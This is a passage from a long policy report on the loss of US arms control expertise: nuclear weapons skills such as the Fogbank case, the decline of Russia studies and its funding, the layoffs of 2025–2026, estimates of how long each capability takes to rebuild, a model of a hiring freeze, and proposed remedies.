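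Hiring was also difficult. After years with little recruitment, many engineering students no longer knew the laboratories existed. Classified work required American citizenship, which ruled out over 40 percent of graduate students in electrical engineering. Private companies offered high salaries, while workers in the complex doubted the government's commitment to their work and feared more closures. After hearing these concerns, the commission worried that the programme looked like a "sunset industry".

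The commission also examined how the weapons complex passed on knowledge. Staff were archiving data and specifications for each type of weapon, but the commission could not tell whether the work had the money or priority it needed. Training depended mostly on working beside experienced people, who might be too few once hiring picked up. The commission saw a particular problem for technicians at the plants, who would need some techniques only rarely because components fail at different rates. A year later, NNSA found that it no longer had the staff or the plant to make Fogbank.

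The commission said the programme was not in crisis but needed to act quickly. It made twelve recommendations.

| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| National commitment | Tell the workforce clearly and repeatedly that its mission will last |
| Programme management | Finish a long-term plan for refurbishing warheads; improve cooperation between the Energy and Defense Departments and between the laboratories; modernise the plants; give one official clear authority over the complex |
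| Personnel | Plan how to replace retiring specialists; give contractors more freedom over pay and hiring; expand training; create a reserve of former weapons workers |
| Oversight | Set up a permanent advisory committee; strengthen congressional oversight |

Of these proposals, the reserve is the most interesting for a field where people expect a lull. The commission modelled it on military reserves, whose members are paid to stay available and train periodically to keep their skills. It had found no plans in the complex for recalling people with critical skills who had moved to other jobs, even jobs at the same site.

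### What followed

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises on safety at weapons sites, had raised the problem before the Chiles Commission did. In December 1993 it formally recommended that the Department of Energy keep access to weapons expertise. *Rec. 93-6 Maintaining Access to Nuclear Weapons Expertise*, the department's index of the correspondence, shows that the department did not issue a plan until February 1996. The board closed the matter on 27 April 1999, eight weeks after the commission had found continuing gaps. The board may have been satisfied on the narrower question of safety, but the sequence suggests that a formal recommendation and a plan were not enough to keep the skills.

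Congress created NNSA in response to the wider problems. This partly met the commission's call for clearer authority, but a few years later the W76 manager still could not control construction of the plant his programme depended on.

Early results were poor. The Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001), which Congress had also set up, told the Senate that February that it had found "deep morale and personnel problems" and growing deficiencies in the production plants. In its final report, the panel saw some progress but said much more remained to be done.

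Chiles led another study in 2008 that also covered nuclear skills in the armed forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that his task force made 23 major recommendations and criticised every body involved, including Congress. The task force wanted the Defense Department, the Energy Department and NNSA to exchange staff so that the remaining specialists would stay in the field. The B61 refurbishment shows why the military needed such people. According to GAO, the Air Force officer responsible for overseeing that work lacked the technical expertise to do so, and the Air Force did not object that tests were missing until NNSA was preparing for full production.

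### Why Congress paid to keep these skills

The government planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year for ten years on maintaining its warheads without testing them. ACDA's budget in its last fiscal year was less than a hundredth of that annual amount. The warhead money paid for much more than expertise, including large plants and experimental machines, but it gave thousands of specialists a reason to stay in practice.

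One reason for the difference is that the warheads still existed and were aging, so laboratory experts had to keep judging whether they were safe and would work. The Navy and the Air Force would complain if the experts fell behind, as the Navy did when its W76s were late, while a team preparing for arms control talks has no such customer.

The test ban also helped weapons designers secure government money, more than it helped the people who negotiated it. When Clinton announced in August 1995 that the United States would seek a complete ban, he called a safe and reliable stockpile "a supreme national interest". His safeguards included staying ready to resume testing if the treaty ceased to bind the country. Supporters of the ban had a reason to fund the laboratories, because senators were unlikely to give up testing if they doubted that the warheads would work without it.

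The Energy Department also treated the ability to make weapons as a largely fixed cost, regardless of how many weapons it had. In 2010 GAO concluded that a smaller stockpile was unlikely to cut spending on facilities and related services significantly, because a sizable part of that spending maintained basic capabilities. The State Department, by contrast, had cut most of its staff for strategic arms talks with Russia in 2005. The Obama administration, which was seeking Senate approval for New START, planned to raise NNSA's weapons budget requests by $4.25 billion between the 2011 and 2015 fiscal years.

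Geography probably mattered as well. The complex had eight main sites in seven states, so many members of Congress had constituents who would lose their jobs if it shrank, whereas ACDA had a small staff and no factories.

Even so, a large budget did not preserve the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. The department had closed the plant before it knew it would need the material again, and in 2003 NNSA took money from the pilot plant for projects it considered more urgent. Managers spend money to preserve the skills they know they need, and in a field with thousands of components they will sometimes overlook one.

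### Staff losses by 2026

The laboratories now give much more attention to passing on what they know. A magazine issue from the Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes new ways of teaching weapons work and a research centre that preserves the laboratory's historical material.

In October 2026, GAO reported that NNSA had lost more staff than it had recently gained, and that the staff cuts had reduced oversight of the security of nuclear material (Newhouse, 2026, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*).

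These losses were in the civil service. Contractors run the laboratories and plants and employ most of the people who design and build warheads, so the finding does not show that those specialists have left. NNSA's own staff decide what the contractors should do and check whether they have done it. Much of the Fogbank delay came from failures in that work, such as the unrealistic schedule and the late change in safety rules.

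The methods also resemble those of the 1990s, when managers cut hiring and paid older workers to retire early. In 2025 the government froze hiring and offered employees months of pay if they agreed to resign. Both approaches let the people with the best alternatives decide whether to go, and mean there are few newcomers to learn from those who stay.

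## Why did the United States lose Russia expertise?

The United States lost much of its Russia expertise because demand for it collapsed after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Government agencies wanted fewer specialists, ambitious students chose other regions, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the intelligence agencies moved many of their remaining Russia staff to counterterrorism. Later cuts to federal training grants made the shortage harder to repair. The weapons laboratories could cite ageing warheads to justify funding requests to Congress, but Russia specialists had no comparable argument once Russia no longer seemed dangerous. The shortage also hurts arms control, because a delegation has to work in Russian and judge what Moscow might accept.

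### How the Cold War produced specialists

Columbia University founded its Russian Institute in 1946 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, and other leading universities built up their own departments. By 1956 the field had grown so fast that scholars decided to assess it, according to *An Appraisal of Russian Studies in the United States*.

Much of the federal money came through two programmes, Title VI and Title VIII. Title VI of the Higher Education Act of 1965 pays for university centres that study regions of the world, and for Foreign Language and Area Studies (FLAS) fellowships. Indiana Public Media (2025) reported that these fellowships could give a graduate student a $20,000 stipend plus tuition. Title VIII covers only Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It began with the Soviet-Eastern European Research and Training Act of 1983, and the State Department's Bureau of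 Intelligence and Research (INR) has run it for over three decades, according to the department's *Title VIII Fact Sheet* (2020). Organisations such as the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, and the Social Science Research Council used the money for language training and research grants.

Stephen Hanson's career shows how federal programmes combined to support a Russia specialist. Park recounts in *Decline in US Expertise on Russia* that a FLAS fellowship paid for Hanson's first trip to Leningrad and a Title VIII grant helped him finish his first book. He later ran a centre at the University of Washington that Title VI supported. Hanson said that a deep understanding of the region "takes 20 years". In a 2014 letter to the New York Times, Hanson and Hale named two private foundations, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the MacArthur Foundation, among the donors that had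 trained regional specialists.

Students would give up that much time only if they had a good chance of getting a job afterward. During the Cold War, universities, the government and the spy agencies all offered such jobs.

### Demand fell first

The job market for Russia specialists "imploded" in 1991, in both government and research, according to a Carnegie Endowment vice president quoted in PONARS Eurasia's *Why Washington Must Try Harder to Understand the Kremlin*. Universities closed research programmes and cancelled Russian classes.

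Some of the best evidence about what followed comes from *The State of Russian Studies in the United States* (Gerber 2015). Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, surveyed universities and scholars for the Association for Slavic, East European, and Eurasian Studies, and interviewed officials and think tank staff in Washington. The officials said that the flow of Russia specialists from the top graduate programmes had dropped soon after the Cold War. Some blamed complacency, saying the government and the public had assumed that Russia would eventually become a friend. One senior official said, probably exaggerating, that "nobody with any real ambition and chops" had gone into the field since the early 1990s. Gerber suspected that the recent crisis over Ukraine might have affected the officials' memories.

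The intelligence agencies also lost Russia expertise. *As Russia reasserts itself, U.S. intelligence agencies focus anew on the Kremlin* (Miller, 2016) cites former officials who said that at the height of the Cold War the agencies often devoted 40 percent or more of their staff and resources to the Soviet Union and its communist allies. By 2016 they spent at most 10 percent of their budgets on Russia, even after two years of increases. The comparison overstates the fall because the Cold War figure includes countries that had since joined NATO. Neither figure counts analysts, but officials told Miller that the number of Russia analysts and Russian speakers had dropped twice, first during the "peace dividend" of the 1990s and again after 2001, when managers moved staff from the Russia sections to counterterrorism units.

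Training grants held up for longer. The figures below come from Inside Higher Ed and, for 2014, from an announcement by Park.

| Fiscal year | Title VIII funding |
|---|---|
| Early 2000s, yearly average | About $4.5 million |
| 2012 | $3.3 million |
| 2013 | None |
| 2014 | $1.5 million |

A lack of grants cannot have started the decline in expertise, because specialists were already leaving the field in the 1990s and Title VIII was still paying out $4.5 million a year a decade later. The grants probably slowed the decline. Hanson and his co-author Henry Hale thought the shortage of specialists would have been much worse without the grants.

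Cutting the programme saved Congress and the State Department very little, since in 2012 it cost less than a tenth of ACDA's last annual budget. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) reported that the Wilson Center, the Social Science Research Council and others reduced or cancelled the programmes they ran with the money. Doctoral students had to look for other grants, few of which suited their subjects, according to The Moscow Times' *Key Russia Program Axed Amid US Government Cuts*. Universities usually spend the money a year after Congress provides it, so the gap fell in the academic year 2013–14, when Russia seized Crimea. Title VI had already lost over 40 percent of its funding in 2011.

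### What the universities still produced

In early 2015 Gerber sent his survey to 44 institutions, and 36 replied, including most or all of the leading ones. The table gives his counts of people working on Russia. He counted a doctorate if at least a quarter of the thesis concerned Russia.

| Field | Tenure-line faculty | Current PhD students | PhDs granted since 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavic languages and culture | 161 | 218 | 127 |
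| History | 69 | 115 | 66 |
| Political science | 50 | 57 | 35 |
| Anthropology | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Economics, sociology and geography | 29 | 13 | 11 |

Together, these universities produced about seven Russia specialists a year in political science, the field closest to the questions officials ask. In economics they produced four over five years, which left few people able to judge, for example, how much Russia could afford to spend on its forces.

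The same universities also awarded about 65 master's degrees a year with a focus on Russia, and Gerber found that these programmes supplied government offices and think tanks with graduates who had at least basic Russian. Graduates of a two-year programme can fill junior posts, but they do not replace the people Hanson had in mind when he spoke of 20 years.

Gerber's survey was a snapshot and cannot show how far the numbers had fallen since 1991. A second survey, *The State of Russian Studies in the United States* (Gerber and Zaslavsky 2023), found that universities took in fewer doctoral students interested in Russia between 2017 and 2022 than between 2009 and 2014, and had fewer faculty who knew the country. Scholars also made fewer and shorter research trips there. Research project funding and the rate of publication in academic journals held steady.

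### Was the problem numbers?

Some of the people Gerber interviewed in 2015 thought the talk of a crisis was overdone. Think tank staff said they still had good applicants, many of them native speakers of Russian with better training in research methods than the older generation. Several thought Soviet expertise had been overvalued in the late Cold War, leaving its veterans "spoiled". Government officials worried more, perhaps because many of their jobs require American citizenship and a security clearance, which rules out some of those native speakers.

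Many of the remaining specialists studied other subjects. Political science departments had come to value theory and statistical methods over regional knowledge, and their students took fewer courses about Russia. Two-fifths of the social scientists in Gerber's survey said that one of the worst faults of research in their field was that it focused too much on the discipline's own concerns at the expense of describing Russia accurately. Several people in Washington told him that interest in Russia's domestic politics remained strong while interest in its foreign policy had declined. A university could therefore employ an excellent scholar of Russian regional elections but have nobody who could say how Moscow would react to a missile defence proposal.

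Officials also made less use of the experts they had. According to *Russia Experts See Thinning Ranks' Effect on U.S. Policy* (Horowitz 2014), President Clinton gave real power over Russia policy to Strobe Talbott, who knew the country well, but later White Houses treated Russia as one priority among many and had fewer aides with both deep experience and influence. Training more students would not have changed that. Academic researchers also briefed policymakers less often in 2017–2022 than in the earlier period. Some told Gerber and Zaslavsky that the best way to influence officials was to teach them while they were students.

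These problems need different remedies, but after Russia annexed Crimea, public commentators mostly called for grants. Grants can produce more specialists and steer some of them towards foreign policy, but they cannot make a president listen to specialists. In 2026, for example, the administration did not take its nuclear experts to the talks with Iran.

### Crimea and the invasion of Ukraine

Officials told Miller that Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 had caught the United States unprepared. One former Western intelligence officer mainly blamed a lack of capacity, because terrorism, Iraq, Afghanistan and the Arab uprisings had absorbed so much energy. But The Moscow Times' *After Crimea, West's Spies, Armies to Raise Russia Focus* (2014), which quoted him, also noted that the West once had far more Soviet specialists, and they mostly missed the signs of the Soviet collapse. Putin shared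 his plans with only a small circle and took great care to avoid foreign surveillance, so a larger Russia staff might also have missed the decision to annex Crimea. A larger staff might still have persuaded officials to worry sooner, since Russia had fought Georgia in 2008 and then raised its defence spending by some 30 percent.

In 2022 the agencies got the hardest part right when they warned that Putin would order a full-scale invasion, which many allied governments doubted. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) reports that officials described the agencies' subsequent intelligence sharing as unprecedented in breadth and speed.

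US intelligence agencies badly misjudged the fighting in Ukraine, expecting Kyiv to fall within days, according to the Associated Press article *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* (Merchant and Lee, 2022). Ignorance of Russia was only part of the reason. Analysts knew that Russian troops had low morale and lacked experienced sergeants, but not how much these weaknesses would matter together in a large war. Sue Gordon, a former senior intelligence official, thought analysts had relied too much on counting Russia's weapons.

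Experts outside government often made the same mistake. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War*, Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien argue that leading specialists misjudged the two armies, and that their certainty was as remarkable as their error. A specialist on the Russian military replied to an earlier version of this criticism in War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022), conceding that Russia's performance had shocked the field but warning against simple conclusions about Russian power. Most academic Russia experts had not predicted the invasion. Since so many people who knew Russia well were wrong, more experts like them might not have done better.

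Some analysts correctly argued that Ukraine would hold out, including those at INR, the State Department's small intelligence bureau. In an interview with Federal News Network, the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews said that INR's typical analyst had covered the same countries for more than 15 years, whereas the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency traditionally moved people after two or three. INR had also commissioned polls in eastern Ukraine, which suggested that Russian speakers there would resist an invader, so it is hard to tell how much of its success came from experience and how much from better information. Because the agencies' records are still classified, outsiders hear mostly about INR's successes.

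Another account suggests that the United States misjudged Ukraine's will to fight partly because senior officials gave too little weight to their own experts. *Why the U.S. Was Wrong About Ukraine and the Afghan War* (2022) quotes a US official who said that Ukraine experts had "clearly and repeatedly" told the White House and Congress that Ukrainians would probably resist. The official was anonymous and had an interest in defending the agencies, so the account may not be accurate. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight, and later called this a bad assessment. A shortage of experts may also have contributed. Officials told Gerber in 2015 that the shortage of specialists on Russia's neighbours, including Ukraine, was even worse than the shortage on Russia.

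### Partial recovery

After Crimea, Congress added tens of millions of dollars for intelligence work on Russia, and the CIA assigned dozens of new recruits to that work. Few spoke Russian, and officials told Miller that the recruits would need years of training before they could run spies. The agencies were also slow to spend the new money. According to Myre's *At 75 the CIA is back where it started* (2022), the CIA's director, William Burns, had by then focused the agency more firmly on Russia and China.

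The universities did not recover in the same way. Title VIII funding returned at less than half its 2012 level, and the declines that Gerber and Zaslavsky measured all came after Russia's annexation of Crimea had shown why the subject mattered. The 2022 invasion of Ukraine drew some students to study the region, but not Russia. Between autumn 2021 and autumn 2022, enrolments in Ukrainian courses more than doubled, while those in Russian fell by about 7 percent.

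Because of the war, American scholars could also no longer realistically travel to Russia for research, as earlier specialists had done to learn their trade. Of those surveyed, 89 percent said the war had been very bad for research on Russia in their field. A student who started in 2023 could read Russian sources and interview exiles, but could not spend a year in a Russian city as Hanson's generation had.

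### The losses of 2025 and 2026

The State Department's layoffs of July 2025 reached INR, the bureau that had stood out in 2022. David Abramson, a senior analyst of Russian foreign policy who resigned soon afterwards, described the dismissals in Abramson (2026), in *How the Secretary of State Degraded his Own Intelligence Agency*. The department dismissed six of his colleagues. Five were senior analysts with an average of 15 years' experience, and three worked on Russia or Ukraine:

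- the only INR analyst covering relations between the United States and Russia
- a specialist with nearly 20 years' work on Russia's dealings with the Middle East, including Iran
- an analyst of the former Soviet states who had just become the only one covering Ukrainian politics

Abramson left in protest and writes as an opponent of the administration, but his account is specific, and other reporting broadly supports it. Kyiv Independent's *US State Department fires Russia and Ukraine analysts in recent layoffs*, citing the New York Times, said the dismissals followed a merger of two INR offices and that several employees who worked on Russia and Ukraine remained. Six people is a small number for the State Department, but INR assigns each subject to one analyst, so a single dismissal can leave nobody who knows a subject well.

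The trend elsewhere in the intelligence agencies is less clear. Marc Polymeropoulos, a former CIA officer, said in Michigan Public's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026) that counterterrorism now came second to the threats from China and Russia. This reverses the priorities that drew staff away from the Russia sections after 2001. But the administration was also cutting several national security agencies, so a higher priority need not mean more Russia analysts.

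The administration cut training at the same time. In February 2025 a directive from Secretary of State Rubio ended Indiana University's Title VIII fellowships, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Title VIII fellowship program terminated after State Department directive* (2025). But a year later students could again get Title VIII scholarships for Russian courses run by American Councils, an exchange organisation, which funded them from grants it already held, according to the University of Michigan CREES's *Title VIII Funding is Now Available* (2026).

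The Education Department cut Title VI more completely. In spring 2025 it disbanded the office that ran the programme, including the seven people who directly administered the grants, according to ASEEES's *NewsNet March 2026* (2026). On 10 September it told universities that it would not continue their grants, because the programmes did not "advance American interests or values". NAICU's *Funding for International Education Terminated* reported that the department moved the whole $86 million to historically Black colleges and universities. The loss included about 220 FLAS fellowships a year for the study of Russia and its neighbours, at 14 centres, worth around $4 million. Ohio State's Slavic centre (CSEEES) said in its *Update on U.S. Department of Education Funds* that it lost nearly $500,000 a year.

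Congress restored part of the Title VI money in its next budget, but an Inside Higher Ed article reposted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) warned that the damage might still be irreversible. That is too strong for centres with large endowments, such as those at Harvard and Columbia. Public universities like Indiana and Ohio State depend far more on federal grants, and doctoral students who leave for lack of a fellowship seldom return after funding is restored.

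The administration also put most of the Wilson Center's staff on leave in spring 2025. The center had housed the Kennan Institute, one of the main places in Washington where Russia scholars met officials.

### Foundations and nuclear policy

Private donors pay for the think tank and university posts where arms control experts work between government jobs, or while a president who does not want them is in office. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the field's largest donors, announced that it would end its grants for nuclear policy. The loss of this funding made later government cuts more harmful, because the people whom the State Department dismissed in 2025 were looking for work in a field that had already lost a major source of pay.

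Rose Gottemoeller's time at the Carnegie Endowment's Moscow office gave her recent knowledge of Russia, which she brought to the New START talks. The Russian government closed that office in April 2022.

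## Which capabilities take longest to rebuild?

Senior negotiators and working relations with foreign officials take longest to rebuild. Congress can restore a budget within months, but a recruit needs close to 20 years to be ready to lead a delegation, and funding cannot make another government willing to talk. Everything on the Arms Control Association's December 2026 list of losses, from trained people to working routines, depends on staff who stay in the field.

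The table runs from fastest to slowest. "Measured" means that a comparable case took that long, and "judgement" marks an estimate from indirect evidence.

| Capability | Likely time to rebuild | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority and budget | 3 to 18 months once leaders agree | Measured: the laws of 1961 and 1998 |
| Standing in the interagency process | About a year with the president's support | Judgement, from ACDA's recovery in 1969 |
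| Records | 1 to 2 years to organise; impossible if nobody kept them | Judgement |
| Facilities | About 6 years | Measured: the Fogbank plant |
| Cleared and trained staff | 5 to 8 years per recruit | Partly measured: weapons designers |
| Verification research | 5 to 10 years | Official estimate |
| Senior negotiators | 15 to 20 years | Judgement, from individual careers |
| Relations with foreign counterparts | Unpredictable | Judgement |

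### Law, standing, files and buildings

Legal authority is the easiest to restore, partly because most of ACDA's duties are still in law. In 1961 Congress took only three months to enact Kennedy's bill creating ACDA. Delays usually occur because leaders cannot decide what they want. In *Restoring U.S. Arms Control Expertise* (Arms Control Wonk, 2020), Stimson Center co-founder Michael Krepon recalls that the Clinton administration lost most of its first year of arms control to the argument over whether to keep ACDA.

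An agency's standing can return almost as quickly. ACDA went from the margins of strategic arms policy in 1968 to leading the SALT delegation in November 1969. The change needed only a president who wanted it and was just as easy to reverse. According to Krepon, 17 of the agency's top 20 officials left after the SALT I agreements.

Records are cheap to keep, and the law already requires the State Department to hold detailed negotiating files. Someone who knows the subject could probably put neglected files in order within a year or two. If officials never wrote down why they took a position, their successors can learn the reasons only by interviewing those who are still alive.

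New facilities take longer. The Fogbank plant took about six years.

### Verification research

A future treaty may need instruments that do not yet exist. New START's inspectors only had to count covered warheads on missiles, but by 2023 the United States wanted the next treaty with Russia to cover all nuclear weapons, including stored and short-range ones. GAO's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023) explains why this is harder. A warhead is far smaller than a missile, so it is hard to track by satellite. Russia often moves its warheads between many more sites than the United States uses, in convoys and trains that look like ordinary traffic. Some Russian missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the two versions look the same from outside.

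Inspectors might therefore have to measure the radiation from an object to confirm that it is a warhead. Sandia National Laboratories is developing a device that compares an object's gamma rays with a recording from a known weapon. The recording could reveal secrets about the weapon's design, so the device encrypts it and the host country keeps the key. NNSA officials told GAO that this kind of protection was still at an early stage.

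According to NNSA's March 2021 plan, instruments derived from New START were largely ready, and a multi-laboratory exercise that year supported this. Officials expected some devices that read a warhead's own radiation to be mature by 2025. Techniques that send neutrons or X-rays into a weapon, which could tell one type of warhead from another, needed five to ten more years. Even that estimate may be too optimistic, because NNSA cannot finish a device until negotiators decide how inspectors would use it.

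Research funding has been unsteady. One of NNSA's two offices for this work spent $9.1 million on it in fiscal year 2018, $1.1 million in 2019, nothing in 2020 and $18.3 million in 2022. The other office spent about $4 million to $5 million a year throughout. The first office's funding returned within two years, but any researchers who had moved to other projects in 2020 may not have returned.

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had reviewed the same field for Congress. Its report, *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), found that the government had no process for working out what verification would require in 10 to 20 years. DTRA, the inspectors' agency, had also shifted its research away from verification, which weakened the link between inspectors and the people who design their instruments. The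 committee advised NNSA to fund verification research steadily, whether or not a treaty was in force or under negotiation, and to work on the hardest techniques alongside the easier ones, because the hardest would take longest.

The committee repeated this advice in a summary of its final report, the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2023). It found that methods for confirming warheads were still not mature, and again asked for a site where researchers could test these methods on real and substitute materials. In the preface, it welcomed a recent increase in attention and funding. The committee's original chair and vice-chair had by then left to run NNSA and its nonproliferation office, so the advice had supporters in senior positions.

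### Specialists and senior negotiators

The Chiles Commission estimated that weapons designers need at least five years beside experienced colleagues, and this is the best available guide to how long specialists take to train. Arms control officers may need longer, because they have to learn the weapons, the treaties, another country and the interagency process. Security clearances probably add some months. The On-Site Inspection Agency needed only months to prepare its recruits in 1988, but many of them already knew Soviet forces.

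Senior negotiators come from the same pool, but much later in their careers. Gottemoeller joined the START delegation in 1990 and led the New START talks 19 years later. A gifted official could lead a delegation sooner, but Hanson also estimated that deep knowledge of Russia takes 20 years to develop.

Arms control experts also need negotiations to learn from. After nearly ten years without real arms control talks, few American experts had dealt with the Russians, according to a 2020 article in The Foreign Service Journal. By December 2026, the gap in talks had grown to more than sixteen years, and there had been no inspections since 2020 to keep American and Russian specialists in contact.

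### Foreign counterparts

The United States and Russia have about 50 years of experience negotiating with each other. Their weapons laboratories also used to work together, which helped overcome Russia's reluctance to use technology in inspections. Nearly all of that cooperation has stopped, according to a study cited by GAO. The United States and China have never negotiated a nuclear arms control agreement, and some of the experts GAO interviewed thought China placed little value on the openness that such agreements require. Several recommended preliminary talks to build confidence, and one State Department official suggested starting with a crisis communication line.

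Relations with foreign counterparts come last in the ranking because another government can delay them for as long as it likes. Washington can still prepare for them. Kennedy proposed training a group of Asia specialists in arms control, like the Russia specialists of the Cold War. If both governments want an agreement, their officials may get to know each other quickly, as American and Soviet inspectors did after the INF Treaty.

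### A model of a hiring freeze

A simple model with invented numbers shows why a workforce takes much longer to recover than a single recruit takes to train.

An office with 100 experienced officers that loses 8 percent of its officers each year and hires nobody would have about 43 left after ten years (100 × 0.92¹⁰). Eight percent was about the State Department's average annual departure rate for civil servants in 2006.

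The office then starts hiring H people a year. Recruits need eight years to become experienced, and they also leave at 8 percent a year, so only 0.92⁸ of them, or 51 percent, stay long enough. From the eighth year on, the number of experienced officers t years after hiring resumes is:

**E(t) = 43.4 × 0.92ᵗ + H × (0.92⁸ − 0.92ᵗ⁺¹) ÷ 0.08**

The first term is the number of veterans who remain, and the second is the number of recruits who have completed their eight years. In the long run, the total approaches H × 0.92⁸ ÷ 0.08, or about 6.4 times the number hired each year. Hiring ten recruits a year can therefore sustain only about 64 experienced officers, and sustaining 100 takes about 16 recruits a year.

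| Policy after the freeze | Hiring resumes | Year 7 | Year 15 | Year 23 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 recruits a year | 43 | 24 | 44 | 54 | 64 |
| 20 recruits a year | 43 | 24 | 75 | 101 | 128 |
| 20 recruits a year, and 30 former officers return at the start | 73 | 41 | 83 | 105 | 128 |

With 20 recruits a year, the office gets back to 100 in year 23. But the number of experienced officers keeps falling for seven years after hiring resumes, because veterans continue to leave and no recruit is ready to replace them. A president who resumed hiring on his first day in office and served two full terms would end with about 33 experienced officers, ten fewer than he started with.

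Rehiring helps most during those first years. If 30 of the 57 officers who left during the freeze came back, the lowest point would be 41 instead of 24. The office would return to 100 only two years sooner, in year 21, because the returning officers would also leave eventually. Many would be near retirement, so they might leave faster than in the model.

The model also starts with no trainees, whereas a real office would have some when the freeze began. If it had enough to replace everyone who left, the office would still have 100 experienced officers after seven years and 78 after ten. Managers who counted only experienced staff would therefore see no decline for most of the freeze, but recovery would still take 21 years at 20 recruits a year.

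### Why losses can speed up

The model keeps the departure rate and the training time fixed, but a long freeze would probably make both worse.

Experienced officers train the new ones. Before the freeze, an office with a full set of trainees would have had roughly one trainee per experienced officer. Seven years after the office began hiring 20 people a year, it would have about 122 trainees and 24 experienced officers to teach them, or about five trainees per teacher. If the shortage of teachers lengthened training from eight years to ten, the office would need 37 years to recover instead of 23. Returning officials would be valuable as teachers even if they stayed only a few years.

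An anonymous civil servant who retired in March 2025 after 30 years in nuclear nonproliferation wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) of having learned from predecessors and taught successors, and said the July layoffs had left the next generation "in tatters". By this account, the department had eliminated the offices for multilateral disarmament diplomacy, and nobody remained who knew how to handle the annual work at the United Nations or the year-round work in Geneva. The civil servant had worked in a neighbouring office that escaped the worst of the cuts, so "nobody" may be an exaggeration, but even if a few experts remained, they would have had little time to teach.

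Poor prospects for promotion also drive people out, and keeping them can do more to rebuild the office than doubling the number hired. At the merged bureau's 2006 departure rate of 12 percent, 20 recruits a year would support only about 60 experienced officers, so the office would never get back to 100. If the rate fell to 5 percent, ten recruits a year would eventually support about 133.

Officers also learn less on the job when there are no negotiations. An officer could complete eight years and count as experienced in the model without ever taking part in talks with a foreign delegation.

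Still, ACDA once recovered much faster than the model suggests. After the departures that followed SALT I, Congress let the Carter administration hire specialists outside the normal Civil Service procedures, and Krepon joined the agency that way. This worked because universities and research institutes already employed people with the right knowledge. Private funding for such posts has since shrunk, so a president who tried this now would probably find fewer candidates.

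### What people have proposed, and what governments have tried

| Remedy | Main benefit | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rehire former officials | Experience at once, and teachers | In single cases, such as Ordway in 2011; bills pending in 2026 |
| Hire outside normal Civil Service rules | New specialists within months | Yes, under Carter |
| Specialist career tracks | Fewer departures | Proposed repeatedly; no clear sign of adoption |
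| Full staffing during a lull | No gap to repair | No; the department cut staff in 2005 and 2025 |
| Semi-autonomous agency inside the State Department | Better access and recruitment | No |
| Independent agency | A separate voice | From 1961 to 1999 |

#### Bringing people back

Besides winning back specialists who had left, Wulf and colleagues wanted the State Department to seek special authority to employ its retired officers. The *Foreign Service Test-Free Reentry Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would allow, but not require, the secretary of state to reappoint some former diplomats without an entrance examination. It covers career members of the Foreign Service who lose their jobs in layoffs or early retirement schemes between 20 January 2025 and 31 January 2030. Its sponsors introduced the bill on 16 July, and it went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. If it has not passed when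 the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it.

A second bill, the Foreign Service Workforce Retention Act, would go further by giving separated diplomats extra rights to re-employment, according to the Office of Sen. Chris Van Hollen's *Van Hollen, Olszewski, Bera, and Schatz Introduce Legislation to Strengthen Foreign Service*. Neither bill covers civil servants, for whom the REHIRE Act looks more useful. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) describes it as a hiring preference for laid-off employees at agencies that are now recruiting, and does not limit it to diplomats. But a preference helps only if the department advertises arms control jobs.

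#### Giving specialists a career

Pierce Corden, a former arms control official, set out five steps in The Foreign Service Journal (2009). The most important was a separate personnel system for arms control, with specialists who would not rotate like diplomats and enough senior Civil Service posts for them to aim for. He wanted the department to keep recruiting good people during a lull, just as the armed forces train officers in peacetime. His other steps were:

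- a place for the under secretary at NSC meetings on arms control, and perhaps promotion to a third deputy secretary
- full staffing and funding for current talks, with some people free to plan later ones and sponsor research
- policy direction that considers verification together with the wider aims of an agreement
- American experts on the staff of international bodies such as the IAEA

Cost was not a serious objection, since the Foreign Service Journal article puts the State Department's arms control staff at no more than 500 at any time, compared with about 200,000 people in American intelligence work. A stronger objection is that the department had little reason to favour a small group of specialists over its diplomats. There is no clear sign that it ever built the separate system. Any president who wanted fewer specialists could also have cut Corden's staff.

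In 2021, Kennedy proposed that the department restore mid-level and senior Foreign Service posts in the T bureaus and link its arms control jobs in Geneva and Vienna to the matching offices in Washington, so that diplomats could build a career by moving between them. She also proposed lending more officers to Congress and the NSC staff and guaranteeing them a job when they returned. She said the department should revive its arms control and verification bureau before any new reorganisation, but the 2025 merger did the opposite.

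#### Restoring an agency

In 2008, Wulf and colleagues described two versions of a restored agency without choosing between them. The first would sit inside the State Department, as NNSA does inside the Department of Energy. Its director would rank with the deputy secretary and could communicate directly with the president. It would replace the department's other arms control offices, so the secretary would get a single view from people who worked only on arms control. They thought its distinct identity would help it recruit scientists.

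The other version would be an independent agency, like ACDA, with its own seat in interagency meetings. Only this version would guarantee that the president could hear an argument the secretary of state had rejected. But the State Department would then rebuild its own arms control staff, which would have more daily influence on the secretary than an outside agency could. The group expected some members of Congress to object that ten years was too short a trial for the merger.

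Krepon thought Republicans in Congress would probably block a restored agency, and that if they didn't, it would be as exposed to hostile appointees as ACDA had been. He preferred to rebuild expertise inside the State Department, but conceded that a hostile president could undo that too.

A new agency would also start with the same shortage of specialists, since it would have to recruit from the few the department still has. Independence might protect an intact workforce from the department's managers, but it would do much less to rebuild one that had already gone, because recruits would still need eight years to develop the expertise.

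## How often are government agencies closed, and what protects them?

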